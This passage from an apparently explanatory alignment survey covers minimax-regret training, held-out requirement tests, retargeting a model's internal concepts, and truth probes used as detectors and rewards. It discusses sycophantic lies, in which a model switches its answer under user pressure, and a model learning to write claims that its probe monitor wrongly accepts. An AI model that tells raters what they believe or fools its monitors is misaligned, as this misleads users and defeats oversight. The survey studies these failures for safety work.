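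Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent comes within ε of the best result against this adversary, its average score in use will also be within ε of the best possible, for any mixture of mazes that the adversary could have chosen. The mouse can see the whole maze, so it can behave in a way that has zero regret in every maze. An agent within ε of that result has a regret of at most ε on every such mixture, including the one it meets later.

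This argument does not depend on simplicity. "Go to the corner" would still fail even if it were a thousand bits shorter than "go to the cheese."

In the experiments, ordinary training produced corner-seeking agents until about 10% of the mazes had the cheese elsewhere. With the regret-based methods, 1% was enough to prevent this. These methods store the mazes in which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on them repeatedly. The more advanced method also makes random edits to the stored mazes. When it could calculate regret exactly, it worked even if only one maze in 100,000 had the cheese outside the corner. If none did, it worked only when its edits could move the cheese out of the corner.

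Exact regret is rarely available, so a practical method must estimate the best possible score, for example from the agent's best past attempt. This estimate failed in a game about collecting keys to open chests. Most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was worth having. The exposing mazes had 10 keys and only 3 chests, and the agent seldom did well in them by chance. The method therefore underestimated the agent's regret there, and ordinary training did better than the more advanced adversary.

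Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the exposing cases. If the reward comes from a mistaken rater, the method could do harm. An honest chatbot has no regret when the rater knows the answer, but high regret when the rater thinks, for example, that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The adversary would therefore pick questions the rater gets wrong, and training on them would teach the chatbot to agree with the rater's false beliefs.

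### Testing on requirements held back from training

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose replacing the single score with a large collection of requirements, which they call proxies. For a self-driving car, one might be to stop fully at stop signs and another to avoid rare hazards. Each has its own test cases, measure of error and limit on acceptable error. Separate limits prevent slightly better predictions on wide, empty roads from making up for occasionally steering into an obstacle, which could happen with a single score for imitating human drivers.

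The developers then train on some requirements and test on others drawn from the same collection. A model that has learned only to satisfy the training requirements should fail some of the new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how many tests this takes. Suppose the developers want to know whether the model exceeds the limit by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 1% of requirements. They can draw 600 new requirements and test the model on 35 examples of each, for 21,000 examples in all. If the model is that bad, the chance that it passes all 600 is at most 5%.

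This guarantee doesn't depend on what is simple for the model, but it covers only a finished model. If the developers change the model after a failure, they need fresh requirements for the next test.

The test also doesn't produce a good model. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a training method that repeatedly gives more weight to the requirements that earlier models failed, then switches at random among the trained models. For 600 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their theorem requires about 30,000 rounds, with one model trained in each. Fewer may be enough in practice. The theorem guarantees success only on the training requirements, and they leave open how many of these are needed for a model to satisfy new ones, which depends partly on inductive bias.

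The choice of requirements matters even more. If the same raters judge every answer, a chatbot that says what those raters believe will pass all 600 tests. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI agent could write the requirements, but warn that the agent might share the blind spots of the model being tested. Tests would be more useful if the developers knew something the raters didn't, for example that they had hidden a security flaw in a program.

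### Choosing the concept inside the model

If a model already contains the intended concept, developers might select it directly instead of relying on training to do so. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth describes this as finding the AI's internal concept of the target, finding the part that searches for plans, and making that part search for the target. The intended concept would then only have to exist in a form that people can find, even if training would have favoured a similar one.

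Wentworth expects that developers will have to express the target in the AI's own concepts rather than pick it from a list, and he guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". He wouldn't rely on the method for a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. *The pointer resolution problem* raises the related worry that the AI may have only a very fuzzy concept of what we care about.

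Readers also doubted that there would be a separate search to redirect. A strong chess program relies on shortcuts for judging who is winning, and those are useless if you ask it to keep as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. Straight-line distance, for instance, helps find a route to any point in a maze. He also pointed out that people take on new goals at work all the time.

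Current tools can do part of the first step. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested probes trained only on easy questions that the quirky models answered truthfully. To a significant extent, these probes could recover the truth about hard questions that the models answered wrongly.

But a probe can also learn a property that often matches truth but isn't the same. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from a model's fourth layer onwards. On statements containing "not", however, the probes from layers 4 to 10 classified true statements as false and false ones as true. They may have learned something like whether the things in a statement go together, which matches truth when the statement doesn't contain "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

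The distinction between truth and what people believe is harder. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using five kinds of truth, such as facts, logic and events in fiction. A probe trained on one kind usually worked on the others. The researchers then tested the probes on sycophantic lies. They asked the model a science question, asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer, and kept the cases where the model switched. The probes scored about 0.55 at telling these lies from honest answers, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

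A probe trained on all the kinds of data, including the sycophantic lies, did well on all of them. So the model does have a general representation of truth, but training on the easy examples alone didn't find it. The developer again needs examples that separate truth from its neighbour. Ying and colleagues could get them without a better-informed rater, by comparing the model's answers with and without social pressure. The comparison shows when pressure changes the model's answer, but not whether the original answer was right.

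Finding the general representation may not be enough to change the model's behaviour. When Ying and colleagues pushed the model's activity in the direction of that representation, its preference for correct answers weakened slightly. Pushing in directions specific to one kind of truth worked better. The model may therefore contain a general concept of truth without using it to decide what to say.

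Developers can also use probes as the reward. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) used them to reduce false claims by the language model Gemma-3-12B. A stronger model that could search the web labelled claims and corrections, and probes learned to predict those labels from Gemma's internal activity. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and other probes scored the result. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model.

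Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from Gemma making fewer false claims on its own. The other 48 came from corrections inserted into the text as Gemma wrote it, with 35 due to improvements in what it wrote next and 13 due to the corrections themselves. So the result is better evidence that probes can support a useful checking system than that they can give a model the goal of telling the truth.

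Prasad and colleagues do rely on simplicity here, arguing that a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, whereas a small probe reading existing concepts can fit them in fewer. That should rule out many complicated mistakes, but "what the stronger model would accept" could still be one of the simple options. During training, they also run the probes on a frozen copy of Gemma, which can't learn to disguise its internal activity. The model in training could still learn to write claims that the probes wrongly accept. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also uses internal signals as a training reward, so how accurate probes remain under this kind of training is becoming a practical question.

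### What each method needs

| Method | What it assumes about simplicity | What happens if the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on length | Translating is shorter than simulating a person | Training selects the simulator |
| Penalty on computation time | Reusing the predictor's inference is faster than simulating a person's | Training selects the simulator because it is faster |
| Penalty on late-stage variables | The predictor works out what is true before what people will believe | The reporter stops once it knows what people will believe |
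| Penalty on inconsistency | Keeping a false story straight takes more work than translating | The reporter learns to look consistent |
| Reward for varied answers | Translating is the easiest way to vary the answers | The reporter varies them at random |
| Stopping early | The system learns the intended concept before the nearby one | The developer preserves the nearby concept, or a cruder one |
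| Withholding information about raters | The nearby concept is long without that information, and the intended one is still short | The system learns the rater's habits anyway, or loses the intended concept too |
| Minimax-regret training | Nothing, but the reward must be right in the exposing cases | A wrong reward there trains the system to repeat the rater's mistakes |
| Held-out requirements | Nothing when detecting failures; inductive bias helps decide whether the model passes | The model fails the test, or passes because every requirement has the same blind spot |
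| Choosing the concept inside the model | A short description picks out the intended concept, and the labels exclude its neighbours | The developer selects a neighbour by mistake |
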